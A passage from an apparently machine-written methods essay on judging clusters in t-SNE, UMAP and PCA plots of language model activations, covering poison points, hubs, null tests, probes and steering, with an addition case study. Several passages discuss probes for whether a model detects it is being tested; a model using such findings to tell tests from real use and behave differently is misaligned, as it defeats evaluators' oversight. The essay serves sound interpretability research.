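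The theorems' conditions are sufficient for t-SNE to show clusters, but not necessary. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, 65% of within-cluster pairs violated the affinity condition, yet the plot still showed the ten digits, with blurred boundaries. Real data seem to break the conditions routinely, so the theorems offer little reason to conclude from a plot without clusters that the data have none.

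### One added point

Bergam and colleagues showed that adding one point to a dataset can remove clusters from its t-SNE plot. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and both t-SNE and PCA showed the two clusters. When they added one "poison point" at the mean of the data, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot but stayed on the PCA plot. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

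Adding a point at the mean doesn't change the principal components, because the point adds no variance in any direction. The PCA plot gains one dot at its center.

If the mean of the data is added as an extra point in t-SNE, it becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. With 2,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, the squared distance between two ordinary points is about 4,000, give or take 126. The squared distance from an ordinary point to the mean is only about 2,000, so the mean is far closer to it than any other ordinary point is.

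The added point takes a large share of every other point's affinity, and the rest is spread more evenly across the two clusters. Suppose the cluster centres are 10 apart and the perplexity is 30. Before the addition, each point's bell curve has a width of about 5, and points in the other cluster get roughly a tenth as much affinity as those in the same one. Afterwards, a curve that narrow would give the added point almost all the affinity and make the perplexity close to 1, so the program widens the curve to about 13. The added point then gets just over half of each point's affinity. The other 399 points share the rest, with those in the other cluster getting about three quarters as much as those in the same one. In software that keeps only 90 neighbours, the added point's share is about 40%.

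Lower perplexities give the added point a larger share, and a perplexity of 1 gives it everything. Bergam and colleagues prove that clusters can then become undetectable. They compare a dataset in which all points are equally far apart with one that has two clear groups and a silhouette score of 0.42. Once a point is added at the mean of each, the two datasets have the same set of possible t-SNE plots. Nobody uses a perplexity of 1 in practice, so the experiments are the relevant evidence for ordinary settings.

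One added point did less damage to UMAP's clusters, though several could change their shapes considerably. UMAP may be less affected partly because it limits how much weight a single neighbour can have. With 15 neighbours per point, the weights add up to 3.9 and the nearest neighbour gets 1, or about a quarter of the total. The rest goes to 14 ordinary neighbours, most of them in the same cluster.

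### Points near the mean in real data

A more realistic test used RoBERTa embeddings of BBC news articles. Bergam and colleagues found that adding 220 points, about 10%, could halve the silhouette score of the original articles, grouped by topic, on the t-SNE plot. They made each point by averaging one of two *k*-means centroids with the embeddings of ten randomly chosen articles, so the new points linked articles on different topics. Real articles are unlikely to produce embeddings like these, so the test shows that t-SNE can be fragile on language model embeddings but not how often this happens without added points.

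Hubs are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. They arise naturally, but in a much milder form than a single point that is everyone's nearest neighbour. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that in high dimensions, being slightly closer to the mean than most points is enough to make a point a hub. *GICDM* (2026) found hubs in the embeddings of every image encoder it tested. Even in the least affected case, the top 1% of points appeared in others' lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of points never appeared.

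Li, Kluger and Landa (2025), in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*, show how uneven noise creates hubs. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the clean points and $y_i$ and $y_j$ the noisy ones, then

$$\|y_i-y_j\|^2=\|x_i-x_j\|^2+r_i+r_j+\epsilon_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the squared lengths of the two noise vectors and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is a fluctuation that averages zero. When t-SNE computes the affinities around point $i$, the term $r_i$ is the same for every neighbour and cancels. The term $r_j$ doesn't, so points with little noise look close to everyone.

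Uneven noise can also produce clusters in a projection that aren't in the data. Li and colleagues simulated points on a circle in 10,000 dimensions with very uneven noise, and t-SNE showed them as several disconnected blobs.

### Neighbours in the 4,096-dimension example

Nothing needs to be added to hide the clusters in the earlier example, in which two kinds of prompt are 10 apart along one direction and five nuisance directions have variance 100. If the variation follows bell curves, a direction with variance $v$ contributes $2v$ to the average squared distance between two prompts of the same kind, and $8v^2$ to the variance of that squared distance. The average is therefore

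$$5\times 200+4091\times 2=9182,$$

and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{5\times 8\times 100^2+4091\times 8}\approx 658.$$

The average is only 100 higher for prompts of different kinds. This 1% difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation, most of which comes from the five nuisance directions.

Among 1,000 prompts, about 70% of a typical prompt's 30 nearest neighbours are still of its own kind, compared with 50% by chance. This is because nearest neighbours come from the lower end of the range of distances, where a difference of 100 matters more. A t-SNE or UMAP plot would probably show a single blob with the two kinds slightly unevenly mixed, even though a linear probe separates them almost perfectly.

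The table shows how this changes if the researcher removes the nuisance directions, reduces the data with PCA, or does both. All values come from the same kind of calculation, and the shares are approximate.

| Data given to t-SNE | Standard deviation of squared distances within a kind | Added between kinds | Own-kind share of 30 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 coordinates | 658 | 100 | 70% |
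| Top 45 components | about 670 | about 116 | 75% |
| Nuisance directions removed | 181 | 100 | 80% |
| Nuisance directions removed, top 45 components | about 160 | about 116 | 90% |
| The same, with perfectly accurate components | 19 | 100 | nearly 100% |

Removing the nuisance directions helps most if we then reduce the data to accurate components. The standard deviation then falls to 19, and the two kinds stand out clearly. But 1,000 prompts are too few to find those components in 4,096 dimensions, and the noise components that PCA keeps have a variance of about 8 instead of 1.

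PCA alone helps little with 1,000 prompts, because the five nuisance directions have the largest variance and PCA keeps them all. With 10,000 prompts, each prompt has many neighbours that nearly match it in those directions, and PCA removes most of the remaining noise. Over 90% of a prompt's 30 nearest neighbours are then of the same kind as the prompt, so the clusters may well appear. The same model could therefore seem to have no clusters in a small study and two in a larger one.

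### When PCA discards the property first

PCA can also remove the property altogether before t-SNE or UMAP runs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of ten languages a word came from (chance accuracy 0.1). On the full activations, the probes had an accuracy of at least 0.96 at every layer of every model.

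The study then split the activations into the principal components that held 98% of the variance and the remainder. In the middle layers of all the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, probe scores fell to about 0.09 on the main components and rose to at least 0.99 on the remainder, which held 2% of the variance. The OPT and XGLM models did not show this reversal.

In those middle layers, even keeping the components that explain 98% of the variance would have removed almost all the linearly readable information about language before t-SNE was run. A plot without language clusters would then have reflected the preprocessing rather than the model.

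### What a plot without clusters supports

Arora and colleagues' theorem implies that if t-SNE with strong enough early exaggeration shows no clusters, that is strong evidence that the data don't contain a few round, well-separated clusters of the kind the theorem covers. Real data seldom contain such clusters, so their absence tells us little.

A plot with no visible clusters suggests that, under the chosen distance, preprocessing and settings, the data has no separate groups whose points are mostly neighbours of each other. This is stronger evidence against compact groups about as large as the perplexity than against groups of thousands of points, which t-SNE can split into pieces. The evidence is only suggestive in both cases, because hubs (points that are near neighbours of many others) can hide groups of any size.

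The plot gives very little information about properties that lie along one direction among thousands, and some properties that matter for safety may be of this kind. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied how to detect false answers from the activations of three language models with about 7 billion parameters. A simple linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.952, where AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer above a random true one, and 0.5 is chance. Most of the signal was a shift between the average activations for true and false answers, and removing that one direction reduced detection to chance. As in the 4,096-dimension example, a probe can easily detect such a shift even if it has little effect on which points are neighbours.

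The opposite conclusion also needs evidence from classifiers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. On t-SNE plots, false answers that rely on a strong association, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, overlapped with correct answers. False answers without such an association were more distinct.

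The overlap alone would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the difference. But Cheang and colleagues also tested existing detection methods on LLaMA-3-8B, and these scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on the association-driven errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. These low scores support their argument much better than the plots do. Still, 0.69 is above chance, so the activations may contain some of the information that the plots seem to lack.

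## Checks that turn a plot into evidence

A plot of activations can suggest a hypothesis about a model, but testing it usually requires the original high-dimensional activations. The first test depends on whether the projection is linear and whether the plot shows clusters.

| Plot | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, clusters visible | The groups are at least as far apart in the full space as on the plot, if the axes are unscaled and at right angles | Do new prompts fall on the same sides of the gap, and could prompt format explain it? |
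| Linear, no clusters | Any large groups with the same mean on the plot are only a limited distance apart, which the variance of the third component determines | Look at later components, then train a linear probe |
| Nonlinear, clusters visible | Under these settings, some groups consist mostly of one another's neighbours, with or without a gap around them | Measure separation in the full space and plot null data the same way |
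| Nonlinear, no clusters | Weak evidence against compact groups about as large as the perplexity | Count how often neighbours in the full space share a label, then train a linear probe |

### Separation in the full space

The simplest check on a visible cluster is to run a clustering algorithm on the activations and see whether it finds the same groups. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering the plotted points, because any distortion in the plot would carry over into the result.

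Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, kept the two steps apart in a study of Pythia-14M, a small language model. They worked with 780,000 "susceptibility" vectors, which are not activations. Each measures how the model's attention heads respond when one token in its context gets more weight in the training data. The researchers first removed a response common to all tokens, because it would have dominated the distances. They then linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly

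$$\text{conductance}(S)=\frac{\text{links from } S \text{ to other points}}{\text{total links of the points in } S}.$$

This gave 510 clusters, including sentence openings and variable names in mathematics. A UMAP plot served only as an illustration. The clusters also stayed coherent in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests they were not a quirk of one small model.

Low conductance does not prove there is a gap, though. In the earlier example of 10,000 evenly spaced points on a line, any stretch of 1,000 points has a conductance of at most 0.008.

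The silhouette score has the opposite weakness, since it can miss real groups. A common rule counts data as clustered if the score is at least 0.5. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, tested this rule on simulated data. With 1,000 points, 15 features and two equal groups, none of the datasets passed before dimensionality reduction. In two dimensions, *k*-means usually passed once the group centres were about four standard deviations apart, with 20 or more points per group. More points hardly helped if the groups were closer than that. The rule gave no false positives on data without groups, but those data were round. It does give one on the evenly spread gradient, which has no groups but scores 0.63.

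When most coordinates carry noise, a split-sample test is more sensitive:

1. Divide the activations into two random halves.
2. Find two groups in the first half and take the direction between their means.
3. Project the second half onto that direction, ignoring any group labels, and look for an empty or thin region in the middle.

In the earlier example with 768 dimensions and centres 10 standard deviations apart, the silhouette score was only 0.03. With 500 points in each half, the direction estimated from the first half would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the true direction, and projecting the second half onto it would give two peaks 9.7 standard deviations apart.

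Step 3 doesn't use the cluster labels because a probe trained to predict them can be misleading. If the labels come from the same activations, the probe can succeed on held-out points even when an algorithm has cut a single blob in half. The split-sample test can also mislead if the data form an arch, because an arch thins out in the middle of an axis. A wide empty region is therefore stronger evidence of separate clusters than a dip in density.

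### Comparing with null data

Null data are artificial data that resemble the activations but contain no clusters. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, describe a test of this kind called SigClust. It divides the points into two groups, usually with *k*-means, and computes the cluster index

$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{\sum_{i\in C_1}\|x_i-\bar x^{(1)}\|^2+\sum_{i\in C_2}\|x_i-\bar x^{(2)}\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2},$$

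where $\bar x^{(1)}$ and $\bar x^{(2)}$ are the group means. The index is 0 if the points in each group coincide and 1 if the two groups have the same mean. The program then simulates perhaps 1,000 datasets from a single Gaussian with the same variances along its principal components, and repeats the clustering on each. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as the real one.

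Keefe and Marron applied SigClust to gene activity in 551 kidney tumours. The *k*-means split had an index 11.8 standard deviations below the average for null data. But SigClust couldn't confirm a group of three tumours that stood well apart on the PCA plot, because three points barely affect the sums. A weighted version, which counts small groups more heavily, supported both divisions.

A low p-value shows only that the data do not come from a single Gaussian. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) warns that uniform or heavy-tailed data may not count as one cluster under this definition. Splitting evenly spread points at the midpoint gives an index of 0.25, while splitting a bell curve there gives 0.36, so with enough points SigClust would report a significant result for a gradient with no gap. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing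 with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) instead compares the data with a single-peaked distribution that need not be Gaussian.

SigClust can also miss real clusters. In the example with 4,096 coordinates and five nuisance directions, the split between the two kinds of prompt has an index of 0.995. Halving the data along a nuisance direction gives a lower index, 0.986, so *k*-means would return that split instead, and the result would look just like one from null data.

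For a t-SNE or UMAP plot, a researcher can run the same program on the simulated Gaussian, with the same settings and number of points. If the resulting plot breaks into similar islands, the islands in the original plot are not evidence of clusters. If it doesn't, the activations have some structure that a Gaussian lacks, but they don't necessarily have gaps between groups of points.

Shuffling labels tests whether the groups match a property such as language. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, randomly reassigns the labels and recalculates the score for how well the two match, many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$, so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels, including any search for the best layer or component. A significant result shows that the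 labels are related to the activations, but it doesn't explain why they are related.

### Rerunning the plot

Islands that move or vanish with a new seed or a slightly different perplexity are poor evidence of cluster structure. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) describes ways to measure this instability. One adds a little noise to the data, and another draws random subsets of 70% of the points. The researcher then compares cluster membership between runs, using only the points that both runs include. To compare the plots themselves, the researcher lists each point's nearest neighbours in two runs and divides the number of points in both lists by the number in either list. If two lists of ten have five points in common, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

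It is best to vary the method and the starting layout as well as the seed, because runs that start from the same PCA layout tend to agree anyway. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried and including some of the other plots as supplementary material.

Stability can rule out some software artifacts, but some false clusters are also stable. For example, *k*-means with two groups will split an evenly spread gradient near its midpoint every time.

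### Trustworthiness and the width of a gap

Researchers sometimes report a quality score as proof that a plot is faithful. The usual one is trustworthiness, which measures how far neighbours on the plot were already neighbours in the full space. The documentation for scikit-learn's *trustworthiness* function, part of a widely used Python library, gives the formula

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j\in N_i^k}\max\big(0,\;r(i,j)-k\big).$$

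Here $n$ is the number of points, and $N_i^k$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ on the plot. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest neighbour of $i$ in the full space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. A plotted neighbour adds no penalty if it is among the $k$ nearest in the full space. Otherwise, the penalty increases with its rank. The score lies between 0 and 1 as long as $k$ is less than $n/2$. With many points and a small $k$, a random layout scores about 0.5, so 0.7 is closer to a random layout's score than to a perfect score of 1.

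A high trustworthiness score doesn't show that a gap is real, because the formula uses each point's nearest neighbours but not the distances on the plot. For example, a plot might cut a line of 1,000 evenly spaced points into ten islands with wide spaces between them. With $k=10$, only the few points beside each cut lower the score, because their plotted neighbours all come from one side. The trustworthiness is about 0.9999, and it would be the same if the islands were a thousand times farther apart.

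Continuity is the counterpart of trustworthiness and penalises a plot for separating true neighbours. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives its formula, which swaps the roles of the plot and the full space, and notes that almost all existing measures check local structure. Continuity penalises the cuts between the islands, but so few neighbouring pairs straddle them that the score is still 0.9975 if the islands keep their original order.

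Ranks also don't measure whether clusters are compact. The blood-cell data and their nearly equidistant impostor have the same ranks, so any given plot would have the same trustworthiness score for both.

A low neighbour-preservation score doesn't refute a gap on a PCA plot, because the proof that the gap is real doesn't depend on how many neighbours the plot gets wrong.

### New prompts and trivial causes

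A direction fitted to labels can separate even noise, so the plot should show only activations that were not used to fit it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair framing the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use, and evaluated it on four separate datasets.

Testing new prompts from the same templates is not enough, because they will repeat any difference in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined linear probes that seem to detect whether a language model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova matched the two sets for length and trained probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An AI model then rewrote ordinary user requests in benchmark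 formats, such as multiple-choice questions.

The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. Giving user requests an academic tone made almost no difference. Evidently the probe had learned to recognise a rigid layout.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and the error on rewritten requests fell sharply, to 7.2%. This second probe may still have partly learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues.

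The wording used to frame a task can change the measured direction even when the task text is identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to frame a task as a test and six ways to frame it as ordinary use, and calculated a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 combinations. The cosine between two directions was 0.9995 when they came from the same framings but different tasks, and 0.37 when the framings differed.

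The choice of framings also affected the conclusions. Each direction gives a score for how well it separates test prompts from ordinary ones in a given model. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between that score and model size was 0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Adding framings made the comparison between models more reliable, while adding tasks hardly helped. A researcher who sees two clusters on a plot should therefore repeat the plot with several wordings of each condition before drawing conclusions about the model.

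An easy first step is to colour the same plot by prompt length, template, source and last token. If one of these variables matches the clusters as well as the intended label does, the next step is to collect prompts in which that variable and the label vary independently. These checks can rule out only the confounds that somebody thought of.

### When expected clusters do not appear

A researcher can check later principal components more quickly by scanning a histogram of each of the first 50 or so than by plotting pairs. If the data has labels, the researcher can measure the difference between classes along each component and compare the largest difference with the largest found after shuffling the labels. Taking the largest in both cases accounts for having searched 50 components.

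A few dominant directions can also hide a separation from methods that use distances. If $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are the principal components to remove, the cleaned activation is

$$x'=x-\sum_{k=1}^{m}(u_k^{\top}x)\,u_k .$$

Sometimes a single coordinate distorts the structure. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numbers language models give when asked about their own states, looked for directions that separate responses under two opposite system prompts. In one model, a coordinate with very large variance made the separation collapse or reverse over whole ranges of layers unless each coordinate was divided by its variance. Removing a direction can also delete the property of interest, so it makes sense to compare results before and after removal.

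The choice of token also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that in one of its six models, Nemotron3-49B, the last token separated test prompts from ordinary ones only in the first few layers, so it also averaged the probe's score over all prompt tokens.

#### Neighbours with the same label

The neighbourhood hit is the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have its label. *MAPLE* (2026) uses it to judge plots, but it works equally well in the full space, where it shows whether there was any label structure for t-SNE or UMAP to draw. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, it averaged about 70%. With shuffled labels and 1,000 prompts, the average would rarely differ from 50% by more than about a percentage point, so the two kinds of prompt are clearly different in the full space.

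The baseline depends on the class sizes. If 90% of prompts are English and 10% Finnish, random neighbours share a label 82% of the time.

Checking neighbours can also show that the labels are too fine. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined the neighbour graph of a dataset with six classes before plotting it. The links suggested three groups, one with three of the classes and another with two. The projection showed much the same grouping, so the mistake in this case was to expect six clusters.

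#### Probes with a control task

A linear probe can find a separation that hardly affects which points are neighbours, but high accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorised. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

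| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

This control needs adapting for whole prompts. If every prompt is unique and the labels are random, even a very flexible probe will score at chance on held-out prompts, because nothing it learned in training applies to them. A stricter control assigns a random label to each template, topic or last token, so that a probe can succeed by recognising those.

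*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a well-designed control for position. Its probes separate successful from failed activations along a model's written reasoning. Because success rates differ between positions, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

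However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the probe can identify each word from the activations, so comparing selectivity between models can be misleading.

#### The smallest separation the test could find

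"We found no clusters" means little unless the reader knows what the analysis could have found. One way to measure this is to plant a separation in the real activations:

1. Assign the prompts to two random halves.
2. Move the halves a distance $\Delta$ apart along a random direction.
3. Repeat the whole analysis, and increase $\Delta$ until it reliably shows two groups.

In the 4,096-coordinate example, groups have to be about 20 apart to show on the plot. A researcher could therefore report that the plot rules out two equal groups 25 apart in such a direction, but not two equal groups 10 apart. Small groups need a separate test, in which the researcher moves perhaps 1% of the prompts.

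Probes can detect much smaller separations than PCA can. Even without the nuisance directions, PCA on 1,000 prompts misses two equal groups less than 2.85 standard deviations apart. A difference-of-means direction trained on the same prompts would classify about 67% of new prompts correctly at a separation of 2 standard deviations, and about 55% at a separation of 1. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so even 55% would be distinguishable from chance.

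### A search with null groups

Random groups can serve as null data for a whole research pipeline. Levinson (2026) used them this way in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, a search for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Earlier work had trained small transformers on sequences that depended on a hidden state. The transformers' activations formed shapes with one corner per state, and a point's position between the corners encoded how probable each state was. Levinson wanted to know whether a model trained on ordinary text also has such "belief geometries".

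The search used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 learned directions, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. Levinson grouped directions that spanned similar subspaces and fitted a shape with three or more corners to each group's activity. Thirteen groups fitted well enough to examine closely. Levinson then regrouped the directions at random, keeping the group sizes, and screened the new groups in the same way. Three passed, so a good fit alone was not strong evidence.

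The main concern was an artefact called tiling, in which a group of directions fills out a triangle only because each is active in a different part of it. A point's position in the triangle then carries no information beyond that of the single most relevant direction. To test for this, Levinson predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens, first from a point's position in the shape and then from the best single direction. Position did significantly better, either near the corners or in the interior, in five of the 13 real groups and in none of the three null groups.

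Levinson calls this contrast the central result, but three null groups are too few to make it convincing. If five of the 16 groups passed at random, all five would be real groups about 29% of the time. The null groups were also mostly larger, with 17, 47 and 51 directions against 4 to 26 for the real ones. A larger group has more single directions to choose from, so the best one is harder to beat. Dozens of null groups of matching size would have made the test much stronger.

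The null groups were more useful in showing which other checks didn't work. Predictions for the next token differed more between corners than within them in all 13 real groups, but also in all three null groups, so this check doesn't separate real groups from null ones. Levinson also tried steering, adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how its output changes. The eight real groups with clear enough corner labels scored between 0.118 and 0.419 for moving the text towards the intended corner, and the null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only one real group scored higher than the best null group.

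### Structure the model may not use

A cluster can pass all these tests and still play no part in the model's computation. Some interpretability researchers argue that looking at one layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations, which may not be features of the model. Three simple cases support this:

- A network receives two numbers that always lie on a certain curve, but it treats them as unrelated. The curve appears in its activations even though no computation uses it.
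- Red and blue squares and circles form four clusters. Later layers might treat them as four categories, or read colour and shape separately. The plot is the same either way.
- Ten neurons together compute the square of a number, and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them. PCA on the ten neurons has no information about which sum that is.

One reply is that activations are still a sensible place to start, because they contain the information that later layers use, and researchers can test afterwards which features affect the output. Critics of relying on activations alone largely accept this, but point out that such tests use information from the rest of the model, which is what they were asking for.

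Another reply is that a description can be useful without matching the model's own categories. Someone who learns that a model distinguishes red squares from blue circles has learned something, and can work out the effect of "red" by combining the effects of red squares and red circles. But a list of every neuron's value is also accurate, and it explains very little. The argument therefore limits plots of activations to claims about what information is present and how it is arranged, though it doesn't make them useless.

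Steering helps to test whether the model uses a direction. Suppose a later layer reads the weighted sum $r^{\top}x$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation, where $v$ has length 1, changes that sum by

$$\alpha\, r^{\top}v=\alpha\,\|r\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the direction the layer reads. If the output changes as predicted, something downstream is sensitive to $v$, which no plot can show. But a direction at 60 degrees to the one the layer reads still has half the effect, so success doesn't prove that $v$ is the model's own feature. A large enough push can also disrupt the model whatever the direction. Comparisons with random directions of the same length, or with null groups like Levinson's, are therefore essential.

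The complementary test is to remove a direction and see whether the model's output changes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't show whether a model needs a property. The same information may be readable along other directions. Researchers often conclude from an unchanged output that the model doesn't need the information, but they should first train a new probe after the removal to confirm that the information is gone.

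## Published plots of language model activations, read with these checks

Addition is a good test case for these checks because every intermediate step has a known right answer. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-4B to solve 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and recorded its activations as it wrote each digit of the answer. Their main plots show the final layer's activations at the fifth digit. Each activation has 2,560 coordinates.

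Each digit of the answer depends on the raw sum, which is the total of the digits in that column, and the carry from the columns to the right (0, 1 or 2 when adding three numbers). If the raw sum is 11 and the carry is 2, the model should write 3.

### Digits and carries in Qwen3-4B

On the UMAP plot, the activations formed ten groups, one for each digit the model wrote. Each group contained three smaller ones, one for each carry value. Activations whose raw sums ended in the same digit formed threads through neighbouring groups. For raw sums ending in 1, the thread ran from "1 with carry 0" through "2 with carry 1" to "3 with carry 2". Most activations from wrong answers lay between groups, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the model makes mistakes when uncertainty about the carry shifts an activation along its thread.

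The ten digit groups are partly a result of where the researchers recorded the activations. Right after this point, the model multiplies the activation $h$ by a vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ and, in this experiment, writes the token with the largest product. So $w_3^{\top}h>w_4^{\top}h$ whenever the model writes a 3, and the reverse holds whenever it writes a 4. In any model, activations at this point are linearly separable by output, though there need not be gaps between the groups.

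The carry groups are more informative because nothing about the final step requires them. Only the digit groups were visible in the PCA plot, whose two components explained 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance. Ten digits and three carries make thirty groups, too many for two axes, which is a simpler explanation than the nonlinear structure Wen and colleagues infer. The third component could explain up to 8.22% of the variance, so by the bound for hidden groups, a group with a thirtieth of the points could have the same mean as the other points on the plot even if the distance between their means in the full space were 1.13 times the typical distance between two activations. The PCA plot is therefore very weak evidence about how far apart the carry groups are.

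Among points where the model writes the same digit, the carry and the last digit of the raw sum also divide the activations in the same way. When the model correctly writes 3, a carry of 0 means the raw sum ends in 3, a carry of 1 means it ends in 2, and a carry of 2 means it ends in 1. Colouring these points by the last digit of the raw sum would give the same three groups, so the plot can't show which of the two the model represents within a single written digit.

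The trustworthiness scores, based on 50 neighbours, were 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. Neighbours on the two nonlinear plots were therefore nearly always close in the full space. But the score doesn't measure the width of gaps, so it can't show whether the carry groups are separate or whether the threads are continuous.

The UMAP settings are more reassuring, because Wen and colleagues used 300 neighbours per point instead of the default 15. If the thirty groups were equally large, each would have at most 333 points, so many points near the edge of a group probably had links to the next group. The order of the groups along a thread therefore reflects the data better than it would at the default setting.

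### Is agreement between t-SNE and UMAP independent evidence?

The t-SNE plot showed the same digit and carry groups as the UMAP plot. Wen and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that the pattern comes from the activations and not from one algorithm. Agreement between two methods is most convincing when they tend to fail on different data, but t-SNE and UMAP share many failures. Both rely mainly on near neighbours, and both produced much the same clusters from the impostor version of the blood-cell data, in which the points are nearly equidistant.

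Suppose t-SNE and UMAP both always show real groups, but each also shows false ones in 20% of datasets that have none. If their errors were independent, both would show false groups in only 4% of those datasets, and adding a UMAP plot to a t-SNE plot would make the evidence five times stronger. If UMAP instead showed false groups in 80% of the datasets where t-SNE did, both would show them in 16%, and the UMAP plot would make the evidence only 1.25 times stronger. These rates are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth.

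Agreement between the two methods makes a software quirk or an unlucky random start less likely. The match with the carry is better evidence, since neither method was given the carry labels. Activations with the same carry must tend to be neighbours, but both methods could exaggerate the space between the carry groups.

### Tests in 2,560 dimensions

Wen and colleagues also ran several tests that don't depend on a projection. A linear probe identified the carry with 96.84% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The carry is therefore linearly readable, even though PCA didn't show it.

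This doesn't prove that the model has one carry direction for all ten digits. If the activations form thirty tight groups in 2,560 dimensions, a linear probe can learn practically any assignment of those groups to three labels. One control would be to give each of the thirty groups a random carry label and see how well the probe does. Another would be to train the probe on seven of the digits and test it on the other three.

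To test whether the threads are continuous, the researchers defined a carry potential,

$$\Phi=\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{r_j}{10^{j}},$$

where $r_j$ is the raw sum of the column $j$ places to the right. The whole-number part of $\Phi$ is the carry, so $\Phi=1.96$ means a carry of 1 that is very nearly 2. For each thread, they compared $\Phi$ with the cosine distance, in the full space, from the middle group. The result was a V: the distance was smallest for the middle group and larger on both sides. The threads for raw sums ending in 8 and 9 were exceptions, because they would have to pass from digit 9 to digit 0.

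Three separate clusters with nothing between them would also give a short distance in the middle and longer ones on either side. If the activations form a continuous thread, their position should also change with $\Phi$ *within* each carry value, so that activations with $\Phi=1.9$ are closer to the carry-2 group than those with $\Phi=1.5$. Wen and colleagues describe a smooth gradient like this, but on a UMAP plot. Calculating the correlation in the full space, separately for each carry value, would test this more directly.

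The model's errors are better evidence for a continuous carry signal. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some noise and then rounds down. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of an error is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With the fitted value of $\sigma=0.05$, the predicted error rate is 16% at $\Phi=1.05$, 2% at $\Phi=1.10$ and practically zero at $\Phi=1.5$. The real error rate did peak near whole numbers, and the formula explained 80% of its variation. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five.

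### Steering from a 4 to a 5

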